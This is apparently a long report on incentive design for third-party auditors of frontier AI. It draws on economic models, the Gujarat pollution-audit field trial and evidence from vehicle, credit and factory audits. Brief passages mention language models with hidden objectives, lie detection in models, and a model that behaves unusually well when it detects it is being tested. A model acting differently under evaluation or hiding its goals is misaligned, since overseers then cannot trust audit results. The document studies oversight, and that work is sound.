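Outsiders cannot easily tell when an auditor has stopped looking. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) gives the example of doping in sport, where few athletes might be caught because few are doping or because the testers are not trying. The paper assumes that the athletes themselves have a good idea of their chances of being caught.

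### Planting flaws for the auditor to find

If auditors lose the incentive to look hard because there is too little to find, one remedy is to ensure there is always something to find. Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010) starts with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. Only Bob knows whether he has counted it. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob can report one every night without counting, and if she pays a bonus for reporting no mismatch, he can report that without counting too. With a fixed wage, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count the money.

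In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes some money out of the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he doesn't. Bob now has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

Ann has to pay more for a correct alarm when she tests Bob less often. Suppose counting costs Bob 1 and Ann takes money one night in ten. Under a formula that Rahman derives for a similar case, she pays 10 for a correct alarm and about 1.11 for a correct all-clear. If Bob doesn't count and gives the same answer every night, he earns an average of 1 with either answer. If he counts, he earns an average of 2, and the extra 1 exactly covers his effort. Ann then has to add only a little more to make counting the better choice. If she takes money one night in a hundred, she has to pay 100 for a correct alarm.

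Security agencies already use tests like this, though usually without such exact payments. Rahman's examples include the US Transportation Security Administration, which puts images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens, and government investigators who smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to see whether the border patrol would notice.

An AI regulator could give an auditor a model with a known hidden flaw, or a set of records with a failed test removed. Suppose a share *t* of audits contain a planted flaw and the auditor loses *P* each time it misses one. Thorough work pays if *t·d·P* ≥ *e*, even when no real developer falls short. If 5% of audits contain a planted flaw and the chance of finding it is the same 50%, a loss of $12 million per miss justifies $300,000 of extra work. The regulator needs no back-check, because it already knows the answer. It must also penalise false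 alarms, or the auditor could report a flaw every time.

Researchers have tried the exercise on a language model, though without the payments. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an earlier auditing game in which a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. A regulator that fined the second team would punish it for lacking access, which no amount of effort could have replaced.

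Rahman acknowledges a bigger weakness, which is that if the person who knows about the plant tells the monitor, neither has to work. Ann can take money from the till without telling anyone, but a regulator that wants a flawed frontier model would probably need the developer's engineers to build it. The regulator might do better to plant the flaw in records or have a public institute prepare the model.

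Having someone else do the checking can also make a promise to check more believable, a point Roland Strausz developed in a 1997 paper on delegated monitoring. Rahman gives a simple version, in which a monitor called Robinson checks a worker called Friday. If Robinson owned the firm, he would have no reason to verify Friday's work once it was finished, because he would have to pay Friday if the result was good. A separate monitor who is rewarded for accuracy doesn't have that problem. Similarly, a government that would be tempted to stop auditing once everyone complied can sign a contract that requires an outside auditor to keep checking. The promise is less believable, however, if the government can easily cancel the contract.

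### A race in which developers cut corners

The auditor's effort matters most when developers would cut corners without it. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) studies how a government should pay auditors in that situation if it cannot tell good auditors from poor ones. The paper builds on a model of an AI race from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019).

Two developers compete for a large prize. A developer that skips safety precautions works faster by a factor *s*, but with probability *r* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. Suppose the prize is worth 100 per unit of time to a lone winner working at the safe speed, ignoring the comparatively small cost of the precautions. If both developers take precautions, each wins half the time and earns 50 on average. If both skip them and *s* is 1.5, they finish sooner, and the prize is worth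 150 per unit of time to a winner that avoids disaster. Each then earns 75 × (1 − *r*) on average.

The two developers together are better off being safe if 50 is more than 75 × (1 − *r*), which means a disaster risk above 33%. In general the condition is

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But a developer that cuts corners against a safe rival wins the whole prize unless disaster strikes, so it earns 150 × (1 − *r*) and the safe rival gets nothing. At a disaster risk of 60%, it earns 60 by cutting corners and would earn 50 by staying safe. If the rival cuts corners too, a developer earns 30 by cutting corners and nothing by staying safe. Both developers therefore cut corners and earn 30 each, although they would earn 50 each if both stayed safe.

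At somewhat higher risks, being safe is the better reply to a safe rival, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Take a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. By being safe it earns an average of (50 + 0)/2 = 25. By cutting corners it earns

(150 + 75)/2 × (1 − *r*) = 112.5 × (1 − *r*).

It prefers safety only if the disaster risk is above 78%, or in general if

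*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

Han and colleagues reach the same threshold for a population of developers that copy more successful rivals. So between 33% and 78%, developers would collectively benefit from safety, but each would choose risk.

*Both Eyes Open*, the auditing paper, reverses these conditions in both the preprint (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) and the 2024 article. It defines *p* as the probability of avoiding disaster and then puts safety on the side where *p* is high, but the payoffs require safety to be on the side where *p* is low. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives the same range as the one derived here.

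The basic model counts only the developers' own payoffs and assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it, so 33% should not be read as a tolerable level of risk. With a speed advantage of 4, auditing is useful when the risk is between 75% and 92%. In an example they call purely illustrative, Bova and colleagues give language models a disaster risk of around 50% and a speed advantage of around 4, and conclude that auditing them would mostly be overregulation. A 50% chance of disaster can look acceptable only if harm to others is left out. When they add large harms to outsiders, for example a fifth of the benefit from getting the technology early, auditing becomes much more valuable and overregulation eventually stops being an important concern.

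The range also depends on the prize being close. Han and colleagues find that in a very long race, earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, and safe developers tend to do better.

### Bounties and fees the government can take back

Bova and colleagues add auditors to the race. A good auditor detects corner-cutting with probability 0.6 and a poor one never does, but being good costs the auditor 1 more. When an auditor catches a developer, it slows that developer to half the safe speed. Some developers are always safe and some always cut corners. Conditional developers are safe only if they face a good auditor. The auditor chooses its quality first, and developers see that choice before making their own.

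When the risk of disaster is 60%, a good auditor changes what a developer should do. The printed payoff table omits the speed advantage from one of the cases where a developer that cuts corners escapes detection, so the figures below include it in all of them.

| Rival | Stay safe, poor auditor | Cut corners, poor auditor | Stay safe, good auditor | Cut corners, good auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
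| Stays safe | 50 | 60 | 50 | 44 |
| Cuts corners | 0 | 30 | 40 | 25 |

Whatever its rival does, a developer does better by cutting corners if the auditor is poor and by staying safe if the auditor is good. A conditional developer chooses between the two based on the auditor's quality.

The government now has to give auditors a reason to audit well. It could pay every auditor the same fee, pay a bounty for each developer caught cutting corners, or pay a fee and take it back if it finds that the auditor missed a violation. Bova and colleagues call the last of these a vigilant incentive. Suppose the payment is 1.2 in each case and all developers are conditional.

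| Payment | Good auditor earns | Poor auditor earns |
|---|---|---|
| Same fee for all | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for each catch | −1 | 0 |
| Fee, taken back after a discovered miss | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a good auditor deters the violations it would be paid for catching, and raising the bounty doesn't help. If every developer were cutting corners, a bounty of 10 would earn a good auditor 10 × 0.6 − 1 = 5, a strong incentive to improve. But developers would notice the improvement and stop cutting corners, and the auditor would have its costs but no bounties. It would then let its quality slip, and developers would start cutting corners again.

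An auditor that lets its skills decline may also find it hard to rebuild them. In a model by Marinovic and Szydlowski, a monitor that stops investing in its skills may lose the ability to detect anything.

The fee that the government can take back works because it pays the good auditor for a clean record. A poor auditor's clients cut corners, and it loses the fee when it misses the violations. If a poor auditor never detects anything, the fee only has to exceed the extra cost of being good, which is 1 here. If it catches each violation half the time, the fee has to exceed 1.33, because it will sometimes catch both developers in a race and keep the fee.

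That calculation assumes that the government discovers every miss. If it discovered only a quarter of them, a poor auditor would keep its fee after three out of four misses, and the fee would have to exceed 4. If it discovered none, no fee would be large enough. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government that can itself monitor AI companies well. That is a lot to ask, because a shortage of that ability is a main reason for using private auditors.

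The scheme seems at first to avoid the problem of the fading incentive. Good auditors keep working even though no developer they audit is cutting corners, because developers can see how good an auditor is and would promptly start committing violations if its quality fell.

Without that visibility, the problem returns. If one auditor could cut its effort without its clients noticing, the clients would stay safe, there would be no misses to discover, and the auditor would earn 1.2 instead of 0.2. The same happens if developers are safe whatever the auditor does. In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 developers that imitate their more successful peers, developers sometimes drift towards always being safe. Auditors then grow complacent, and corner-cutting returns. Many but not all auditors end up being good in the range where they are needed.

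It is unclear how well real developers can judge an auditor's quality. A developer that spends weeks answering an auditor's questions will learn a lot about how carefully the auditor looks. But by then the developer has usually finished most of the safety work, so what it learns may only affect how it prepares for the next audit.

Bova and colleagues also find that the scheme works less well with 10 developers than with 50, which is a problem for frontier AI because it has few developers. In their simulations, good auditing collapses when just a fifth of the money is paid as bounties. They warn that a reputation system can work like a bounty if an auditor has to expose violations to win its next job.

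### When the developer offers the auditor a deal

In all these models, the auditor decides alone. But a developer with something to hide can also offer the auditor a reward for a favourable report. Economists have studied this possibility at least since Jean Tirole's 1986 work on collusion in organisations.

Suppose the auditor has found a shortfall for which the developer would have to pay a fine *F* of $20 million. If the auditor keeps quiet, there is still a 10% chance that a back-check will expose the developer, so silence saves it $18 million on average. The developer will pay up to that amount. To rule out any deal, the auditor's expected penalty has to exceed both the business it would lose by being honest and the most the developer would pay:

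*b·L* ≥ *R* + (1 − *b*)·*F*.

With *R* = $3 million, the penalty on the auditor has to be at least $210 million, compared with $30 million when nobody offers a bribe. Doubling the developer's fine raises this minimum to $390 million, so heavier fines on developers make it harder to keep auditors honest.

A developer could bribe an auditor with a consulting contract, a well-paid job or generous access to its next model. Bova and colleagues leave collusion out of their model, but they worry that the rewards for being first with a new AI system are so large that developers could outbid any incentive a government might offer.

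One answer is for the government to outbid the developer. Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier work on law enforcement proposed paying enforcers enough to make collusion irrational. But a large reward for each reported violation is a bounty and has the same weakness when developers respond to the auditor's quality. It also tempts auditors to exaggerate or invent violations.

Another answer is to send a second auditor who is harder to corrupt. In 1993 Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée analysed an organisation with an internal auditor who might collude with the manager and an external one who would not. Back-checks use the same idea, but they fail if the developer can influence the second team as easily as the first.

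Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, show that a government can benefit from making bribes harder to negotiate. It randomises the incentives it gives monitors, so that each monitor knows its own incentives but the party under investigation does not. Suppose every auditor would lose $13 million on balance by hiding a shortfall. A developer that saves $18 million from silence can offer a little over $13 million and be sure of a deal. If instead half of auditors would lose $5 million and the other half $21 million, the average loss is the same, but the developer cannot tell which kind it is facing. An offer that every auditor would accept would cost over $21 million, more than the developer saves. Its best offer is therefore just above $5 million, which half of auditors refuse. Ortner and Chassang caution that random incentives are not always best, because the result depends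 on what each side already knows privately.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

How much business an honest auditor stands to lose depends on how easily its clients can switch auditors. In the model by Bova and colleagues, developers must accept the auditor they are matched with. Where developers can choose, being able to see how good an auditor is makes good auditors an effective deterrent, but it also helps developers find poor ones.

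Economists have studied auditors' incentives most closely in credit rating, where companies that issue debt pay an agency to rate it. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models three conflicts of interest. Agencies can understate risk to attract business, issuers can buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value.

Opinion shopping can mislead the public even when every auditor is honest, because each additional auditor gives a deficient developer another chance of a mistaken pass. If each auditor mistakenly passes such a developer 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, one that asks three auditors and publishes only the most favorable opinion has a 49% chance of getting a pass.

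Auditors will also learn which opinions clients will buy. Lee and Schantl (2017) point out that companies can see a rating privately before they decide to buy it, so an agency that gives a poor rating may lose the fee for work it has already done. In that case, *R* in the reporting condition above includes this year's fee as well as future business.

Competition between auditors can make matters worse. In their 2009 working paper, Bolton and colleagues find that two competing agencies serve investors less well than a single one that rates in the same way, because the issuer can choose between the two. Bova and colleagues, by contrast, expect a market with many auditors to be harder for AI companies to capture, since a company would struggle to collude with most of them. But a developer that picks its own auditor needs to collude with only one. Having many auditors is a much better protection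 when someone other than the developer chooses the auditor.

Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay rating agencies before seeing a rating, and that the law require agencies to disclose every rating they produce. With early payment, an agency can report honestly without risking its current fee, and disclosure stops the issuer from hiding bad results. For AI, a disclosure rule would remove the kind of veto that Anthropic held, but did not use, over METR's 2026 review. Neither measure stops a developer that dislikes its results from hiring a different auditor the next year.

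However, a developer may pay more for a respected auditor if its customers or insurers give more weight to that auditor's opinion. This depends on readers being able to tell a demanding auditor from a lenient one, and the ratings model shows what happens when enough of them can't. AI safety reports are hard even for specialists to judge, so for now it is probably more realistic to assume that readers are trusting.

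### What access, data and computing power can buy

So far the values of *d*, the chance that a thorough audit finds a shortfall, and *e*, the audit's cost, have been illustrative. Goyal and colleagues measured how an audit's accuracy changes with the auditor's resources. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, and varied how much of the audited model each network could see, how many queries or examples it had, and how large it was.

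In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. Data and computing power mattered most. With a reasonably large auditing network, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A gap between average outputs can be seen in the outputs themselves, so an auditor without access to such a model's internals can largely compensate by running more queries.

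In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor on how well it distinguished manipulated answers from honest ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. Seeing the raw score behind each prediction raised the auditor's score by 0.08 on average, and seeing the last and first of the model's three internal layers added another 0.06 and 0.05, respectively.

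The second result means that no bounty, fee or penalty can make extra effort worthwhile until the auditor can see more than the final answer. Without that access, extra effort doesn't raise the auditor's chance of detecting the manipulation.

The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On the same scale, 3,000 example conversations with no access to internal layers gave an average score of 0.90. With access to one layer, just 100 examples gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. Access to more layers added almost nothing, so a developer might reasonably offer limited access instead of full access for detecting lies. However, full access added 0.21 for one model and 0.08 for another, so a rule based on tests of one model may require too little access to the next.

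The results cover three tasks, two of them on tiny classifiers with five inputs. Goyal and colleagues also had labelled examples of manipulation and lying to train on, which a real auditor may lack, and they did not price any of the resources. Their scores show what this kind of auditing network can achieve, and a better method might do more with the same resources.

The most worrying finding for auditors was that the lie detectors did much worse on lies of a kind they had not been trained on. Their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most data and full access, and training on more examples of the original kind often lowered the score slightly. The same could happen to an auditor whose pay depends on finding planted flaws. If the regulator always plants the same kind, the auditor will become very good at finding that kind, and its test results will be a poor guide to its chances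 of finding anything else.

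## A field experiment that changed how auditors were chosen and paid

In 2009 and 2010, four economists tested some of these incentives on working auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how they and the state's pollution regulator changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors of industrial plants. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

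### Plants that hired their own auditors

Gujarat's audits began after farmers sued the state in 1995 for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by ordering outside audits of the plants most likely to pollute. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the trial, describes this history.

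Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed specific scientific degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure.

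Low prices suggest that many auditors nevertheless skipped the measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about $800. Plants under the old rules reported paying about $480 on average, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200.

The board distrusted the reports and gave most of them only a formal review. Manufacturers went to court to end the audits, arguing that the board never acted on the reports. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), the High Court ruled against the manufacturers in 2010 and told the board to use the reports.

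### Four changes at once

The researchers placed 233 plants under the new rules and left 240 under the old ones. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the first group, and the plant had to accept it. The auditor received a flat fee of $900, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit, from a pool of money that the researchers had raised.

Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the audit. The colleges' certificates covered a different class of plant, so they never competed with the auditors for clients.

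In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured by the gap between an auditor's readings and the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

Random assignment reduced the business an auditor could lose by reporting honestly, and the back-checks made dishonest reports more likely to be caught. The penalty for inaccurate reports was vague in the first year, when auditors could only guess that they might lose future work.

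### What the auditors reported and what was there

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. The table counts individual readings, and each plant had several. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it. The all-pollutant figures combine Duflo and colleagues' regression estimates.

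| Share of readings | Old rules, reported | Old rules, re-measured | New rules, reported | New rules, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| All pollutants, just below the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Airborne particles, just below the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The gap between reported and re-measured compliance was widest for airborne particles, where auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant and re-measurement put the figure at 41%.

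Readings can cluster at the limit even when everyone is honest, because companies may do only the minimum, as in the models of a developer facing a pass mark. But here the re-measured readings were widely spread, so the auditors must have invented much of the cluster. They even reported some very clean plants as just within the limit, perhaps because making up a plausible number was cheaper than taking a measurement.

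The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 16 to 31), or about 80%, but did not eliminate them. Auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

The same audit firm reported more honestly when the reform changed who hired it and whether anyone would check its work, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself across both years, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules.

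### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.41. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of that difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

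Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, although the confidence interval just includes zero. The estimated fall in air pollution was small and statistically indistinguishable from no change. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives a simpler figure, a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants, which doesn't reflect how uncertain the effect was, especially for air.

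The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size. The dirtiest plants had reduced their pollution, but many of them were probably still over the limit.

The board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases. An honest audit was therefore a much greater threat to the worst polluters than to plants slightly over the limit.

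The reform also did little about plants that filed no audit. Roughly three in ten plants filed none each year, some because they had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them. The researchers suspect that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants were avoiding the audit.

The reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, according to a tentative estimate. The cost figure leaves out some of what plants spent on reducing pollution, so the net gain is uncertain.

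### Which part of the reform worked

In the trial, every plant under the new rules had a randomly assigned auditor who was paid a fixed fee from the pool and whose work could be back-checked. Because these changes were made together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test them separately.

The accuracy pay started later than the other three changes, which offers some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling during the first year, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the accuracy pay began, reported pollution at these plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend (standard error 0.09), while reports under the old rules showed no such jump. This suggests that auditors became more truthful. But the researchers did not randomise the accuracy pay,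 so they had to assume that nothing else changed at the same moment for only one group. The fall of about 80% in false passes comes from the end of the second year, when all four changes were in force.

Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks also mattered. When the colleges began visiting plants under the old rules, audit firms that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at other plants under those rules, presumably because they realised that those plants might now be checked as well.

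A higher fee alone would probably have achieved little. Auditors under the new rules earned about $420 more per audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that switching from invented readings to real ones would have cost them about $520 more. On average, an auditor could have made more money by taking the higher fee and still inventing the readings. The threat of losing future work, or of a lower fee in the second year, gave auditors a reason to take real readings.

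The researchers argue that each part depended on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for measurements, and without back-checks a plant could bribe the auditor assigned to it. This reasoning is plausible, but it comes from economic theory, not from the trial's results.

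### More inspections by the government

The same team ran a second experiment in Gujarat at about the same time, partly at the same plants. This time they increased the number of government inspections instead of changing private auditors' incentives. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues explain in a report to their funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), that they hired recently retired board staff to visit a random half of the plants more often. Inspections roughly doubled, from two to four a year.

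The extra visits uncovered more violations, and the board issued more citations and threats of closure. But the preliminary estimate was that pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, an account of the final results published in 2018, reports that pollution fell slightly, mainly because plants that would have been just above the limit moved to just below it.

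The inspectors found many more plants polluting at one or two times the limit, but no more at five or ten times. The board already knew about many of the worst polluters and was visiting them often. Because it seldom punished anyone else, the researchers conclude that an average plant would have escaped a penalty even if inspectors had come every day. They compare the system to impounding the cars of one in a hundred speeding drivers and letting the others go.

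In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) use a model based on the experiment to estimate that inspections targeted by the board would reduce pollution three times as much as the same number at random plants. This makes a case for choosing the auditor at random while letting someone with good information decide where to look hardest.

The inspection trial supports the conclusion that extra checks achieve little when most of the violations they uncover go unpunished. The two experiments don't quite support the broader conclusion that better incentives work and more checking does not. They covered different sets of plants, and the estimates are too imprecise to establish that one approach reduced pollution more than the other. The audit reform also increased real checking, because many auditors had probably not been taking all the measurements they reported.

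### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the audit reform in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission and did not introduce it until 2015. Under the reform, software assigned auditors at random and the board set the fee. Both changes were still in place in 2019, according to 3ie.

The board did not adopt the back-checks. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* had announced that someone would double-check the auditors' work, but four years later board officials were still reading the reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suspects that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been responsible.

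Two other parts of the trial are missing from the permanent scheme as J-PAL and 3ie describe it. Plants pay the fixed fee themselves, whereas the researchers paid it from their own pool of money. Neither organisation mentions accuracy pay, which the researchers had left out of their recommendations. Gujarat therefore kept parts of the trial that weaken a plant's influence over its auditor, but not the pay that rewards careful auditing. The researchers never tested this combination, so we can't assume that the permanent scheme prevents 80% of false passes.

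Officials in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms, but by 2019 neither state had changed its rules. Unlike Gujarat, they had no existing body of auditors or court order to build on. In August 2025, India's environment ministry issued national audit rules that also assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear authority and limited transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

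Gujarat has also tried a different approach to air pollution in Surat, where monitors in factory chimneys send the board continuous readings and factories trade permits to pollute. J-PAL reports that factories in the trading scheme cut their emissions by 20–30% compared with those under the ordinary rules. Because factories can sell the permits they don't use, they have a reason to cut emissions further than a fixed limit would require.

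### Applying the results to frontier AI

Duflo and colleagues believe all third-party audit markets share the basic conflict of interest, but caution that their results may not apply to other industries. The reform relied on several conditions in Gujarat that frontier AI only partly shares.

The most important difference is that pollution can be measured and has a numerical limit. The limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so if an auditor wrote 140 and the back-check found 300, the board had good evidence of a false report. Most claims about severe AI risk have no such number. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether a staff survey was adequate evidence of low risk, and no second measurement could have settled the matter. It would therefore be hard to pay AI auditors for accuracy, except on narrow technical tests or for finding flaws that a regulator had planted.

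Re-measurement is also usually harder for AI audits than it was in the trial. If a developer preserved the exact version of a model with its filters and tools, a second team could rerun an automated test fairly cheaply. Repeating interviews or weeks of skilled attacks would cost far more. Even a limited AI audit probably costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with $900 for a full year's pollution audit in the trial.

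Surprise visits would also be less useful for AI audits. Gujarat's plants knew when they would be audited and could run their pollution controls harder on those days, which an unannounced back-check could expose. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave unusually well during both the audit and the back-check, even if nobody at the company knows the back-check is coming.

About nine in ten of the plants in the trial were textile factories, so the auditors did similar work and could be ranked against one another. Frontier developers' systems and internal practices differ, so an auditor could look inaccurate merely because its client was harder to assess. There are also far too few developers for a comparable experiment, but a regulator with so few companies to supervise could back-check some findings from every audit.

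Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them volunteered for the new scheme than it could use, so the board could easily have replaced a poor one. Frontier AI has few qualified evaluators, and they specialise. Random assignment among three or four evaluators would still stop a developer from choosing the most lenient, but developers and evaluators would work together repeatedly and could learn to trade favours. A regulator might also hesitate to dismiss a bad evaluator it could not replace.

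AI audits also take longer to set up than a one-day factory visit. When setup takes longer, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time. They also say that auditors may have a stronger reason to protect their reputations when there are few of them in the market, but they think recent American experience shows that concern for reputation is not enough without regulation.

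Finally, Gujarat's regulator could punish plants for the violations auditors found. In the year before the trial, it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. METR had no power to fine Anthropic or delay a model. Without penalties, or customers who respond to bad reports, honest AI audits could give the public better information without making developers any safer. Gujarat's regulator rarely closed plants that were only slightly over the limit. An AI regulator whose only serious sanction was to take a leading model off the market would probably use it just as rarely, and developers with moderate shortfalls would then have little reason to fix them.

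## The record of private auditors in finance, product safety and pollution control

Private inspectors have checked cars, factories, bonds, company accounts and medical devices for decades, but researchers have rarely studied their work in controlled experiments like the Gujarat trial. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who compared existing records, or from official inquiries opened after something went wrong. Nobody assigned these auditors at random, so other differences between the cases could explain part of what the researchers found.

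### Garages with more rivals pass more cars

In New York State, private garages test whether cars' emissions controls are working. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can compete by being lenient but not by charging less. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Losing a customer is a serious loss for a garage, because servicing and repairs on a single car can be worth over $2,000 a year.

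Bennett and colleagues compared garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. They adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area and year of the test. Each extra rival was associated with a 0.09 percentage point rise in the pass rate. Since 7% of cars failed, this amounts to about one more pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until a garage had five or six rivals.

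The researchers could not retest the cars, so a higher pass rate does not prove there were false passes. Drivers in busy areas might look after their cars better. To separate this from cheating, Bennett and colleagues used a difference in the test rules. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets some of its internal monitors. The test allowed two unset monitors in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one in newer cars, so the trick worked better on the older ones. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 percentage points among the older cars and made almost no difference among the newer ones. Cheating would produce this pattern, but the comparison is not conclusive because good maintenance may also matter more for older cars.

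New garages, which had few regular customers, responded most strongly to competition. Each additional rival was associated with a rise of about 0.29 percentage points at garages in their first year, compared with 0.07 at established ones.

Another check, which looks at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or utility vans, is less convincing. These stations have no customers to lose, so the number of neighbours should not affect their pass rates. Bennett and colleagues report that these stations did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours, but their estimates imply that pass rates fell by about 0.8 percentage points with each additional neighbour. Areas with many stations probably differ from areas with few in some way that the adjustments missed.

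In 2010 the state also made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, including at least one at every garage, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Pass rates still rose with competition. But the effect of each rival was small compared with the total amount of cheating. Earlier studies, mostly of an older exhaust test that was easier to rig, estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed had passed fraudulently. Limiting competition would therefore remove only some of the leniency.

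### Who pays the factory inspector, and who turns up

Clothing and electronics brands often hire audit companies to inspect working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large audit company between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, cannot explain the results. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

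| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| An auditor on the team had inspected the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 2% more |
| The team included men and women, instead of only men | 7% more |
| The visit was unannounced | 3% more, but statistically indistinguishable from no difference |

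The 8% gap looks modest beside the fall in false passes in Gujarat, although the two figures measure different things. Unlike in Gujarat, the brand, rather than the company being inspected, nearly always decided which suppliers to audit and who would pay, so even an auditor paid by the factory had reason to keep the brand happy. The audit company's managers told the researchers that the choice of payer did not depend on a factory's record. But if brands did ask their better suppliers to pay, some of the gap would reflect safer factories.

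Repeat visits raise a similar difficulty, because factories often fix the problems that auditors report. Auditors found almost one fewer violation on a factory's second audit than on its first, and 1.3 fewer on the third than on the second. Short and colleagues adjusted for the number of earlier audits and still found that returning auditors reported fewer violations than auditors new to the factory. The returning auditors may have become friendly with the managers or kept looking in the same places. Rotating auditors would help with both problems, but the new auditors would know less about the site.

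The training result matters because it has little to do with honesty. An auditor who has never learned how managers falsify payroll records will miss underpayment no matter how good the incentives are. More experienced teams also reported more violations, although each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Graduate degrees made no detectable difference.

Short and colleagues treat a longer list of violations as a sign of a better audit. This is reasonable but unproven, since nobody reinspected the factories to count the actual violations. They also describe a clear audit failure outside their data. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan to a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

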